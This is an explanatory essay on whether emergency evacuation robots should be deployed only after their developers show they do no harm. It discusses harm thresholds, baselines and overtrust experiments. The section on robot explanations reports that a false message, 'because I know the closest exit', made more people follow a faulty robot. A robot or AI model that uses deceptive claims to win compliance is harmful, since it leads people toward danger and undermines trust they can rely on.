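# Should safety-critical robots be deployed only after the developer demonstrates they will not cause harm?

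## What is the demand, and which robots does it concern?

An emergency robot is a machine that senses a dangerous situation and acts in it, or directs people in it, without a person controlling each step. Some are already common, such as the defibrillators in airports and gyms, which determine whether a collapsed person's heart rhythm calls for a shock. Others, such as robots that lead people out of burning buildings, exist mostly in laboratories. Alan Wagner, who builds evacuation robots at Pennsylvania State University, holds in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that nobody should deploy one until its developer has shown that it will do no harm. This is a form of demonstration requirement, under which a developer may deploy a system only after showing, with evidence, that it meets a stated safety threshold.

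In Wagner's experiments, a robot leads a volunteer to a meeting room, where the volunteer starts a routine task. Then an emergency breaks out, and the robot offers to lead the volunteer to an exit. In some of the experiments, smoke machines have filled the rooms and hallways. The volunteer has known the robot for a few minutes and has to decide at once. Following it may save time that matters if its route is right, or mean walking past a safe door if its route is wrong. Many people seem to follow either way. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports that nearly three in five participants in a virtual-reality study led by UC Merced followed the robot after watching it lose its way.

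A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people, whether it acts wrongly or fails to act. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026), a framework for teams of search-and-rescue robots, mentions both kinds of failure: a robot may injure a victim or block a route, and poor guidance may leave a person stranded after a robot has found them.

Autonomy makes such failures harder to guard against. When a robot is remotely controlled, a trained firefighter still judges where it should go. The Los Angeles City Fire Department uses remotely operated machines, and Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) describes their main value as keeping crews out of places they might not survive. In an autonomous robot, software decides where to go based on what the sensors have detected so far, so safety depends partly on decisions made from incomplete information, as Dimša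 and colleagues put it. There are also arrangements in between, such as an evacuation robot that first responders can take over remotely, which Wagner would like to see.

Wagner's demand restricts only deployment, which means putting a robot where people will rely on it in real emergencies. He actively wants trials, which are supervised and have an end date, including ones with real robots operating as they would in a real emergency. The Japanese security robot REBORG-Z has been through both. Tokyo Metropolitan Government included it in a demonstration of airport robots at Haneda in 2019, and in August that year the operator of Shizuoka airport, 富士山静岡空港 (2019), announced that the same model would start work as a guard in its passenger terminal.

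The machines that the question covers look little alike:

- Evacuation guides lead or direct people to an exit, or tell them to stay where they are.
- Automated external defibrillators read a heart rhythm and, if it calls for a shock, deliver one or tell a bystander to press the button.
- Automatic ground-collision avoidance takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground when the pilot has not reacted.
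- Emergency landing systems fly and land a light aircraft whose pilot no longer can.
- Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car just before a crash.
- Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, make ordinary trips but sometimes meet an emergency, such as a fire scene or an ambulance that needs the road.

### Wagner's "do no harm" principle

The demand is part of the first of five principles for evacuation robots that Wagner listed in 2021. He had already set out ethical principles for these machines in a 2020 chapter, *Principles of evacuation robots*. He calls the 2021 list "design aspirations", open to refinement, and addresses it to researchers, so it is not a draft regulation. The first principle is that an evacuation robot must not hinder an evacuation. It must not mistakenly direct people toward danger, delay them by blocking a passage or an exit, or slow them by attracting their interest.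 Wagner expects that some evacuees will stop to marvel at the robot during an emergency.

Wagner then turns from the robot's behaviour to the decision to install it. He argues that having no evacuation robots is better than having ones that may increase the risk to evacuees. He would allow robots only in situations where the principle "can be reasonably guaranteed", and only "if the developer has shown that the system will do no harm". He says his main purpose is to prevent premature deployment and the arguments people would use to justify it, including the argument that a shoddy or untested robot should be used because it is better than nothing.

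"Do no harm" is an old maxim of medical ethics, formally called nonmaleficence. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, treat it as one of the basic rules that robots themselves should follow, especially in healthcare. Wagner's version includes a rule of that sort, but it is a demand because it also sets out what developers must prove before any robot goes into a building.

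The sentences of the principle do not all set the same standard. Almost any robot "may" increase the risk to somebody, since no test can rule out every failure. A reasonable guarantee allows a small remaining risk, whereas "will do no harm" allows none. Wagner concludes by listing several ways evacuation robots could backfire, and he expects rigorous testing to help prevent most of them, so a reasonable guarantee is probably closer to what he means.

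### The other four principles

Under the second principle, the robot should give directions that as diverse a population as possible can understand, whatever their age, native language or disabilities. A robot that spoke only English could give some evacuees a better chance of survival than others. Under the third, the robot should be authoritative. Wagner suggests police-style beacon lights and forceful gestures and commands, and warns against childish or overly commercial designs. Under the fourth, the robot should attract attention but keep interactions short, with no question-and-answer sessions. Under the fifth, it should evacuate as many people as possible, as quickly as possible, when evacuation is needed. During a school shooting, it should instead help people shelter in place. Wagner calls saving as many lives as possible the robot's "ultimate goal".

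A robot that guides people with more authority gets more of them to follow it, so more people are harmed when its route is wrong. A robot that everyone ignores can hardly mislead anyone, although it can still cause harm by blocking a corridor. So the more persuasive a robot is, the more its developer should have to prove about the safety of its routes.

The fifth principle, saving as many people as possible, raises a different problem because it counts total lives saved, while the first principle forbids sending anyone toward danger by mistake. Suppose a robot gets forty people out of a tower who would otherwise have stayed trapped, but directs two others into a smoke-filled stairwell. It has served the fifth principle but broken the first. Wagner gives no explicit rule for such a case. One could say that "do no harm" governs whether a robot enters the building at all, and that the fifth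 principle governs how designers shape its behaviour once inside. That removes only some of the conflict, because the ban on misdirecting people plainly applies during the emergency too.

### How far evacuation robots have come

Wagner rates each kind of evacuation robot by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. Level 3 means there is an experimental proof of concept, levels 5 and 6 mean the technology has worked in surroundings that resemble the real ones, and level 9 means it has been proven in actual operation. The ratings below are Wagner's approximations from 2021.

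| Approach | What the robot does | Readiness | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated traffic cop | Moves to a fixed spot nearby and directs people toward an exit | 5–6 | Limited response when the emergency changes |
| Multi-robot handoffs | Stands at a junction and sends people on to the next robot | 4–5 | Gives directions from a distance, not adapted to the person |
| Shepherding | Leads a person or group all the way to the exit | 3 | Hard to build for real buildings |
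| Shepherding with handoffs | Directs the crowd first, then searches for stragglers and escorts them | 3 | Hard to build for real buildings |
| Shelter in place | Patrols and broadcasts warnings and updates | "Near-term", no number | Suits only some emergencies |

Shepherding robots are the kind that people are most likely to follow, but they are among the least ready. In 2021, Wagner knew of them only in simulation. In a virtual experiment he reports, 75% of participants followed a shepherding robot that had made no earlier mistake, compared with 27% when the robots used handoffs. When participants saw a crowd running the other way, the figures fell to 45% and 2%. If the 75% and 27% rates held in a real building, a shepherding robot with a wrong map would lead nearly three times as many people the wrong way as a handoff system with the same error.

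His roadmap therefore starts with the traffic cops, which might clean hallway floors between emergencies, and adds abilities gradually, with significant testing. Each robot would also need to be set up for its building, typically with a map and the locations of the exits, and later changes to the building can make both wrong. In the worst case, Wagner notes, the robot could guide people to an exit that no longer exists. He expects evacuation robots to need annual testing, as other emergency equipment often does.

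Five years later, robots that lead people out of buildings still appear to be rare or absent in ordinary service. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, write that legal liability and complicated questions of trust "largely preclude" robots from guiding people with authority. Research continues on the separate abilities such robots would need. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) describes experiments with a Toyota robot meant to keep doorways open while people follow. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (2026) presents a model that finds safe routes through a burning building, so far on single-storey floor plans. At the final of a Chinese rescue-robot competition in October 2026, robot dogs located trapped people through thick smoke, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition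 drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026). Dimša and colleagues simulated robots leading victims to exits. They found that guidance adapted to the victim rescued more people than continuous leading did, but they detected no fall in deaths.

The guard robot at Shizuoka airport may be the closest thing to a working evacuation guide. In a disaster it can announce an evacuation in four languages, using recorded speech and a large screen. It weighs 180 kilograms and can handle slopes of up to five degrees, so it can't use stairs. The airport does not list leading people out among its functions.

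Robots with no emergency function can also get caught up in an evacuation. A mobile robot that meets a crowd usually freezes. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is safe enough for one robot, but that several motionless robots in a narrow corridor obstruct people trying to leave. They had 56 participants escape along a virtual corridor 2.2 metres wide that contained four robots. Participants liked it best when the robots moved aside and least when they drove down the middle toward the exit. Freezing ranked third of the four behaviours. A group of delivery robots could therefore break Wagner's rule against blocking passages without ever acting as guides.

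### Burden of proof and baseline

The burden of proof determines what happens when there is too little evidence to tell whether a robot is safe. Wagner places it on the developer, so a robot is not deployed without evidence of safety. Under the opposite rule, the robot is deployed unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Both rules lead to the same decision when there is plenty of clear evidence, but the choice between them matters a great deal when evidence is scarce. Evidence about how a robot performs in real fires will usually be scarce, because any one building seldom burns. How much proof is enough is a separate question, since a rule can place the whole burden on the developer and still require rather little proof.

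Any claim about harm also needs a baseline, which is what would happen to the same people in the same emergency without the robot. A building without robots still has exit signs, floor lighting and loudspeakers, and firefighters will be on their way. Wagner considers the signs, lights and announcements reasonably effective at showing people a way out, but they do not adapt to the emergency. In one of his examples, people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. In another, loudspeaker announcements during the 2001 attack told people to go back to their desks. The worse the baseline, the easier it is for a robot to improve on it. But the robot may also change how other people behave. Evacuees might wait for it before they start moving, and rescuers who count on it might hurry less.

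Wagner's phrase "shoddy or untested" combines two different complaints, that a machine is poorly made and that nobody knows how well it works. An imperfect system sometimes fails, at a rate somebody has measured, while an undemonstrated system's failure rate in its intended conditions is unknown and could be very low or very high.

Suppose robot A has been tested in several hundred staged evacuations of the building where it will work, and chose a blocked exit in 2% of them. Robot B is newer and has better sensors, but nobody has ever run it in smoke. B may well be safer, but a demonstration requirement excludes it at any threshold. A strict reading of "no harm" also excludes A, while a rule that asks only for an improvement on the baseline might allow it. People can easily talk past each other here, one defending A because it would save lives that are lost under the baseline, the other attacking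 B because nobody knows what it will do. A robot's status can also change. If the owner moves A to a different building, or closes a corridor it was tested in, the 2% figure no longer applies and A's safety under the new conditions is undemonstrated.

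## What counts as causing no harm?

The sentences of Wagner's principle differ in how much harm they allow, as well as in how sure a developer must be. A robot that must not "hinder an evacuation" could comply by emptying the building sooner, even if one person fared badly. A robot that must not mistakenly direct people toward danger breaks the rule the first time it does this to anyone. A robot that must not increase "the risk to the evacuee" can comply even when an evacuee dies, as long as it had not worsened that person's chances beforehand.

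At least four thresholds could pass for "no harm":

- No harm ever: the robot never injures or kills anyone.
- Nobody worse off: everyone comes out of the emergency at least as well as they would have at baseline.
- Nobody's risk raised: before the emergency, each person's chance of harm is no higher with the robot than without it.
- Positive risk balance: the expected total harm is lower with the robot than without it, whoever suffers it.

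The top two are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot hurries a man down a staircase and he breaks an ankle, but he would have died if he had stayed in his office. The robot has injured him, so it fails "no harm ever", even though he is far better off than if he had stayed.

### A fire with 100 people

Suppose 100 people are in a building when it catches fire. Without a robot, four of them die. With the robot, three die, and one of those three would have lived without it. The other two would have died either way, so the robot has saved two people and killed one.

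The robot fails both "no harm ever" and "nobody worse off" because of Ruth. It has a positive risk balance, since three deaths are fewer than four. But the death counts don't show whether it raised anybody's risk. Suppose ten of the 100 use wheelchairs, and the figures are averages over many such fires.

| | Risk of death without the robot | With a robot that helps everyone equally | With a robot that shifts risk |
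|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 90 other occupants | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Each of 10 wheelchair users | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In the middle version, everyone's chances improve, including Ruth's, and she is unlucky. In the last version, the robot might be sending everyone to the nearest staircase, which draws wheelchair users away from the refuge where firefighters would look for them. The wheelchair users' risk triples while everyone else's halves. The total is the same, but this robot fails the "nobody's risk raised" test.

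"No harm ever" is the easiest of the four to rule out. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), a paper on regulating automated driving, notes that dictionaries and the general public tend to define safety absolutely, as the absence of any risk. Automated vehicles work in a practically open world, where developers can reduce risk to a tolerable level but never remove it. A regulation that required absolute safety could therefore keep them off the road completely. The same would happen to evacuation robots, because a burning building is hardly more predictable than a road.

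### What a trial can show

A developer cannot normally show that a robot left nobody worse off, because nobody can observe the same person in the same fire both with and without it. Suppose researchers installed robots in a randomly chosen half of several thousand identical buildings, waited for fires, and found that 4% of people died without the robot and 3% died with it. They still would not know how many of the three in every 100 who died with the robot would have lived without it. It could be none of them or all of them.

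*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) works out exact limits on the share of people whom the robot killed. That share is at least the survival rate without the robot minus the survival rate with it, or zero if the difference is negative. It is at most the smaller of the death rate with the robot and the survival rate without it. Here the survival rate is 96% without the robot and 97% with it, so the robot killed between zero and three of every 100 people. A bigger trial would not narrow that range because, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a randomised trial gives the spread of outcomes in each group but not how the same person would have fared in the other group.

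A developer could show that a robot left nobody worse off only in extreme cases, where nobody died with the robot or nobody would have survived without it. Some emergency machines come close to the second case. A person whose heart has stopped will almost certainly die without help, so a defibrillator can hardly leave that person worse off. In most evacuations, however, nearly everyone would get out alive without a robot, so there are many people whom an evacuation robot could make worse off. Requiring proof that it harmed none of them would amount to a permanent ban, however good the robot was.

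Trials can reveal harm more easily than they can rule it out. Kallus shows that analyzing groups separately tightens the limits on how many people could have been harmed. If the robot shifts risk onto wheelchair users and their survival rate drops from 96% to 88%, at least 8% of them, or 0.8 of every 100 occupants, must have died because of the robot. The overall death rate does not show this, so a developer who published only that figure would omit harm that the same data could prove. Investigators might also reconstruct a single death, for example from a log showing that the robot sent Ruth into a stairwell that everyone else on her floor avoided.

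Injuries make it even harder to decide what counts as no harm. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example in which tuberculosis patients can receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. A new option replaces the current one whenever it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off. By that rule, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. This circle arises because the rule depends on how many people do worse, not on how much worse they do. A developer who compared each new robot only with the previous model could likewise end up with one that leaves most evacuees worse off than having no robot. Comparing average outcomes instead, as Sawant and Stensrud prefer, always gives a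 consistent ranking.

### Killing one person and saving two

Many people would say that killing Ruth is worse than failing to save somebody else. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a medical example. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered without it, 10% of the total. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour the first treatment, which never makes anyone worse off.

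They propose giving harm extra weight by multiplying the expected harm by 1 + λ before subtracting it from the expected benefit, where λ (lambda) measures how averse one is to causing harm. For the robot in the fire, the benefit is two lives and the harm is one, so the result is 2 − (1 + λ), or 1 − λ, which is positive when λ is below 1. Anyone who thinks a death the robot causes is less than twice as bad as a death it fails to prevent should therefore still accept the robot. When λ is zero, the formula is the same as a positive risk balance, and as λ grows, it approaches "nobody worse off".

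Nonmaleficence, as Hutler and colleagues define it, forbids harming anyone to protect others, even if killing one person would save five. By this standard, saving two people does not excuse the robot's killing of Ruth. Taken alone, the principle would rule out nearly every emergency machine, since a robot that stays switched off never causes harm. Hutler and colleagues avoid that conclusion by treating nonmaleficence as one of several principles, including a separate duty to help people.

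They also hold that people may not use a robot to escape their own duties. A fire warden may not deliberately send one person into the smoke to clear a staircase for others, so the warden may not bring in a robot that would do it. But if the robot sent Ruth the wrong way by mistake, the comparison is less clear, because careful wardens make mistakes too.

It is also hard to decide which harms to blame on the robot. Hutler and colleagues argue that a robot's sphere of responsibility depends on its task and abilities. A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, though it may be responsible for calling an ambulance. Once a robot has started a task, however, failing to finish it can count as causing harm, just as a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient causes the infection that follows. In the fire example, two people died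 with or without the robot. If the robot had begun leading them out and then lost them in the smoke, it might be responsible for three deaths, but for only one if it never reached them. A comparison with the baseline gives one death in both cases.

Philosophers disagree about whether doing harm differs morally from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* begins with two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, agree. For them, keeping the robot out of the building means accepting four deaths instead of three.

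Warren Quinn replies that people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped, so killing needs a much better excuse than failing to save. An unexcused failure to save, like Jones's, can still be as bad as murder. Frances Kamm offers a test in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could turn it onto five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, it would not matter which the bystander chose, yet turning the trolley seems plainly wrong. The same test works on the robot. Suppose it saved two people and killed two others, so that four died either way. Someone who counts only deaths would have no reason to object, but most people probably would object.

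That test suggests that causing harm matters, but not how much. The robot case also differs greatly from the trolley case, where the bystander can see who will die. When a developer installs a robot, nobody knows that it will kill Ruth, and she may well be safer with the robot than without it. The developer still helped to cause her death, since people can kill without intending to. But the objection to killing one person for the sake of others is much weaker if the same decision also improved that person's own chances.

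### Germany's licensing condition

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the federal transport minister appointed, says that licensing an automated driving system is justifiable only if the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", that is, a positive risk balance. If the balance is fundamentally positive, risks that the technology cannot avoid are no reason to keep it off the road. The commission also wants official licensing and monitoring. "Promises" is weaker than Wagner's "has shown", and the rule doesn't specify how much evidence a manufacturer needs.

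The same report forbids offsetting victims against one another, which a positive risk balance seems to involve, and treats killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong without exception. However, the commission argues that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified before anyone knows who the victims will be, if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. That reasoning supports "nobody's risk raised" more than a positive risk balance. It would cover a robot that cut everyone's risk from 4% to 3%, but not one that endangered wheelchair users.

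The commission's remarks on airbags also help with Ruth's case. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills somebody, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent such deaths. So Ruth's family could have a real grievance even if installing the robot was the right decision. The commission's members could not agree on what to do when several people are already in imminent danger and the aim is to save as many as possible, a situation much closer to an evacuation than ordinary driving is.

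Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. They cite a 2020 European Commission report recommending that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. They also note that the law does not excuse someone for causing a death just because they have saved other lives.

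In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a United States in which every car drives itself and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all the dead are children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran red lights. He expects the public to reject such cars, and thinks it would be right to. He instead proposes several separate limits, and a vehicle that fails one cannot make up for it by doing well on another. Among other things, the vehicle must be no worse than human drivers overall, must not put any identifiable group at substantially greater risk, and must not drive in ways that could lose a person their licence.

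Much of this is a prediction about what the public will accept, which is not always what is right. The wheelchair example also suggests a moral reason, since the extra safety for the other 90 people comes from putting the ten at greater risk. But a ban on raising any group's risk requires the regulator or the developer to list in advance which groups count. Wheelchair users, children and people who don't speak the local language would be obvious candidates. Without such a list, Ruth also belongs to the group of people who were near the east staircase on the fourth floor that afternoon, and their risk may well have gone up. If the groups become small enough, "nobody's risk raised" turns into "nobody worse off", which a developer can almost never prove.

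Engineers can train a machine to take some account of how risk is distributed among people. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a driving system whose training penalises large differences in risk between road users as well as high average risk. This discourages the system from reducing total risk by endangering a few people, but does not rule it out.

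Unequal benefit is a separate problem. Wagner's robot that speaks only English might not make anyone less safe, but it would still be unfair to people who don't speak English, and his second principle would rule it out.

### People who never chose the robot

A surgeon asks for consent before operating, where possible, but nobody asked for Ruth's. She may not have known the building had a robot until it rolled up and told her to follow it.

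Wagner notes that people who hear an alarm now decide for themselves how to respond, and many do nothing because they assume it is false. He thinks a robot may act as an authority figure and demand that they leave, assuming it is trying to save lives. Threatening people who refuse, or routinely lying to them, would probably be unethical. His view depends heavily on the assumption that the robot is trying to save lives. If nobody has tested whether following the robot makes people safer, its appearance of authority misleads them even when everything it says is true.

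The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving is warier of machines that give orders. It accepts a care robot that lays out a patient's medicine, but not one that forces the patient to take it. An evacuation robot's orders are easier to refuse because people can walk the other way, but in practice this helps only those who know another way out and can get past the robot and the crowd behind it.

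One reply is that people would have agreed if asked. That is plausible when the robot cuts everyone's risk from 4% to 3%, but not for wheelchair users whose risk rises to 12%, because they have good reason to refuse. A positive risk balance is therefore a poor substitute for consent, and "nobody's risk raised" is a better but still imperfect one. Suppose Ruth was the caretaker and knew every staircase, so that her risk without the robot was only 1%. The robot might then have made her less safe even though the average occupant benefited. People may also object to taking orders from a machine for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival. An owner can explain the robot to tenants and staff, run drills with it and hear objections, but most visitors to a shopping centre or an airport will never get that opportunity.

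### Choosing the baseline

Three deaths could be a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. Suppose ten of the 100 people would die with no help, four with working exit signs and alarms, and two with trained firefighters already in the building. The robot does better than no help or the signs and alarms, but worse than the firefighters.

The fair comparison for a firefighting robot is usually with the protection the building already has, plus whatever firefighters would achieve after arriving. Calling a robot better than nothing therefore uses the wrong baseline for most large buildings. A direct comparison with firefighters is fair only where they are on site from the start, as at some airports, or where an owner wants to replace trained staff with robots.

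Medicine has the same problem. Richens and colleagues would compare a new drug with a placebo, but a negligent decision with standard clinical practice. The amount of harm depends on the comparison chosen. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that several treatments may be acceptable at once, so a doctor can provide proper care and still leave a patient worse off than another accepted treatment would have. Likewise, two buildings might both comply with the fire code, one with regular drills and wardens on every floor and the other with only signs and alarms. The same robot could make the second building safer and the first more dangerous.

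Sometimes the existing situation is unacceptable. If a building's owner has let the alarms break down, almost any robot will look good by comparison. Comparing the robot with working alarms would prevent that, but it would no longer measure how the robot would change safety in that building. Koopman and Widen describe a similar choice for self-driving cars, where regulators might leave drunk drivers out of the human baseline as a matter of policy.

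They also show how easy it is to make an unfair comparison by accident. A new automated car on empty city streets in good weather will look safe compared with the average driver, who has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives through snow. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. A robot tested in a modern office with sprinklers would look just as safe compared with the death rate for all building fires.

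Safety equipment introduced alongside a robot can also hide the harm the robot causes. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary ones, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking and the computer driver makes the car less safe. They call this a risk subsidy. Similarly, a building owner might install robots and better smoke detectors at the same time, and deaths in a fire might fall from four to three. If the detectors alone would have cut deaths to two, the robots cause one extra death in every such fire.

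## Can a faulty emergency robot be worse than no robot?

People who follow a faulty robot toward a blocked exit may end up worse off than if they had only signs and alarms. The robot does little damage if they notice the mistake and go another way. Researchers call it overtrust when someone relies on a machine more than its performance warrants. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) write that people may overtrust a robot because they underestimate how likely its recommendation is to be wrong or how much harm could come from following it.

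Wagner and his collaborators ran most of the experiments on overtrust of robots during evacuations. In some experiments everyone followed a robot that had just got lost, while in others hardly anyone did.

### Following a lost robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the conference room.

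Nobody had told the volunteers to expect an emergency. While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs and was in another direction.

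All 26 participants followed the robot. According to slides by Wagner, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 13 of them had seen it navigate efficiently and 13 had seen it take a roundabout route. Even if one person in five would normally refuse to follow a robot after seeing it take such a route, a group as small as 13 would include no refusers about once in 18 attempts.

The team then tried more obvious faults on 16 more volunteers. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, with six volunteers, the robot pointed into a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency. Some people headed for the room anyway, and most of the six did not leave by the safe way they had come in. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that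 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed, the five exceptions must have come from the later tests.

Only the dark room shows how people respond when the robot's direction is plainly bad. In the main experiment, the 26 volunteers followed the robot despite its earlier mistakes, but it pointed to a real exit, so they did not walk into danger. A good evacuation robot might well point to the same exit. According to Wagner's slides, evacuees tend to leave through the door they entered by, and crowding at choke points can be deadly, as it was in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died.

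*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a later, larger experiment with physical robots. The researchers set off a smoke alarm during what 112 people thought was an ordinary robot study. The robot then offered to lead them, alone or in groups, to a distant and less familiar exit. The paper reports that 95.28% followed, which would fit 101 out of 106 people, so the figure probably leaves out a few participants. It mentions no earlier fault in the robot, so the result shows how readily people follow a robot, but not whether they keep following one that has failed.

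One physical experiment from outside Wagner's group had a very different result. Wagner reports that only about 12% of evacuees followed its robot.

### Virtual emergencies

People are more willing to abandon a faulty robot on a screen than in person. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, gave 129 online participants 60 seconds to escape from a virtual office building. Before setting off, participants chose whether to use a guide robot, and about 70% did. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others wandered for too long or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. When participants then had to escape from a second building, 29 of the 30 who had had a good robot chose to use it again, compared with 31 of the 60 who had had a bad one.

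One failure therefore cut the robot's use roughly in half, but half the participants still chose a robot that had just failed to lead them out in time. Some said they were curious, and others expected it to do better on the second attempt. A few had not noticed the failure. In pilot tests, the researchers had to drop several kinds of failure because people took so long to recognise them. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

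When the researchers offered a small cash bonus for speed instead of simulated survival, distrust had even less effect on behaviour. After a failure, 42 of 60 participants used the robot again, although only 22 of those 42 said they trusted it.

*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) compared shepherding robots with handoffs, using 480 participants in eight groups. In half the groups, the robot made an obvious mistake before the emergency, driving in a figure of eight around an office on the way to a meeting room. In half the groups, a crowd ran the opposite way once the emergency began. The table shows the share of participants who followed the robot.

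| | No mistake, no crowd | Mistake, no crowd | No mistake, crowd | Mistake and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherding | 75% | 60% | 45% | 12% |
| Handoffs | 27% | 19% | 2% | 3% |

When there was no crowd to follow, a shepherding robot's mistake reduced the share of people who followed it from 75% to 60%, a difference that could be chance in groups of 60. When there was also a crowd to follow, the same mistake reduced the share from 45% to 12%. A mistake may deter people from following a robot mainly when they can see an alternative. The 2016 experiment had no crowd, and few participants noticed the exit sign, according to Wagner's slides.

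What the robot says also matters. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, took the case where only 12% had followed, with a faulty shepherding robot and a crowd going the other way, and added a message:

- "Would you like to follow me?" raised the share to 22%.
- Adding "because I am a robot", which tells people nothing useful, raised it to 25%.
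- "Because I am an emergency robot" raised it to 32%.
- "Because I know the closest exit" raised it to 44%.

The first two increases could be chance, so they are only weak evidence that an empty explanation makes people comply. The third was statistically significant, but that message also contained nothing about the route. The most persuasive message was false, because the two exits were equally far away. According to Wagner's slides, apologies and promises, such as telling people that the robot has fixed its camera, can also regain people's trust. A developer can therefore get many more people to follow a robot without improving its directions.

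Some recent studies outside emergencies suggest that a robot's manner can preserve people's trust when it performs poorly. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched for cubes outdoors with a robot dog. When the dog followed them and reacted to what they found, students whose dog searched badly reported about as much trust as those whose dog searched well. When it ignored them, poor searching greatly reduced their trust. A shepherding robot that waits for stragglers would also seem attentive, which could make people slower to suspect that it is lost. But a participant in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), whose robot had cut out during a team exercise, said they would go back only to "half trust".

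### Why the results differ

The fairest comparison between the physical and virtual experiments is among people who had seen a robot get lost on an ordinary errand and had no crowd to follow. In the physical experiment, all 13 of them followed the robot, compared with 60% in the virtual one. If the true rate were 60% in both settings, all 13 would follow it less than once in 700 attempts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

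People probably don't understand a robot's signals any better in person, either. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, showed people a robot's guidance signals in a simulation, on video and in person, and found that people understood them about equally well in all but one set of conditions.

Stress could explain part of the gap. Wagner cites evidence that emergencies trigger a fight-or-flight response that strongly affects decisions, and someone at home on a computer has little reason to feel it. But according to his slides, participants in the 2016 experiment gave it low scores for realism. Some may have followed the robot because they assumed the alarm was part of the study and the researchers wanted them to follow.

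There may be a simpler explanation for why use of the robot halved in the 2017 experiment. The robot first failed during an emergency, while doing the same job it would have to do again. A robot that can't find a conference room might still be able to find the fire exits, so following it in 2016 was not obviously foolish. Robinette, Howard and Wagner say it is hard to tell whether people's reactions in virtual or staged emergencies are closer to how they would react in a real one.

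### Objections to the experiments

Most of the 42 volunteers in the 2016 experiment were college students. Real buildings also contain small children, people with poor eyesight and caretakers who know every exit, and nobody can infer how they would behave from a few dozen students. The online experiments had older and more varied participants, but those participants followed the robot less often.

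Obedience to the experimenter is a more serious problem. The volunteers had agreed to follow a robot as part of a university study, and could reasonably assume that the university would not let it hurt them. People in a shopping centre have not agreed to this, so they might stop following a robot sooner.

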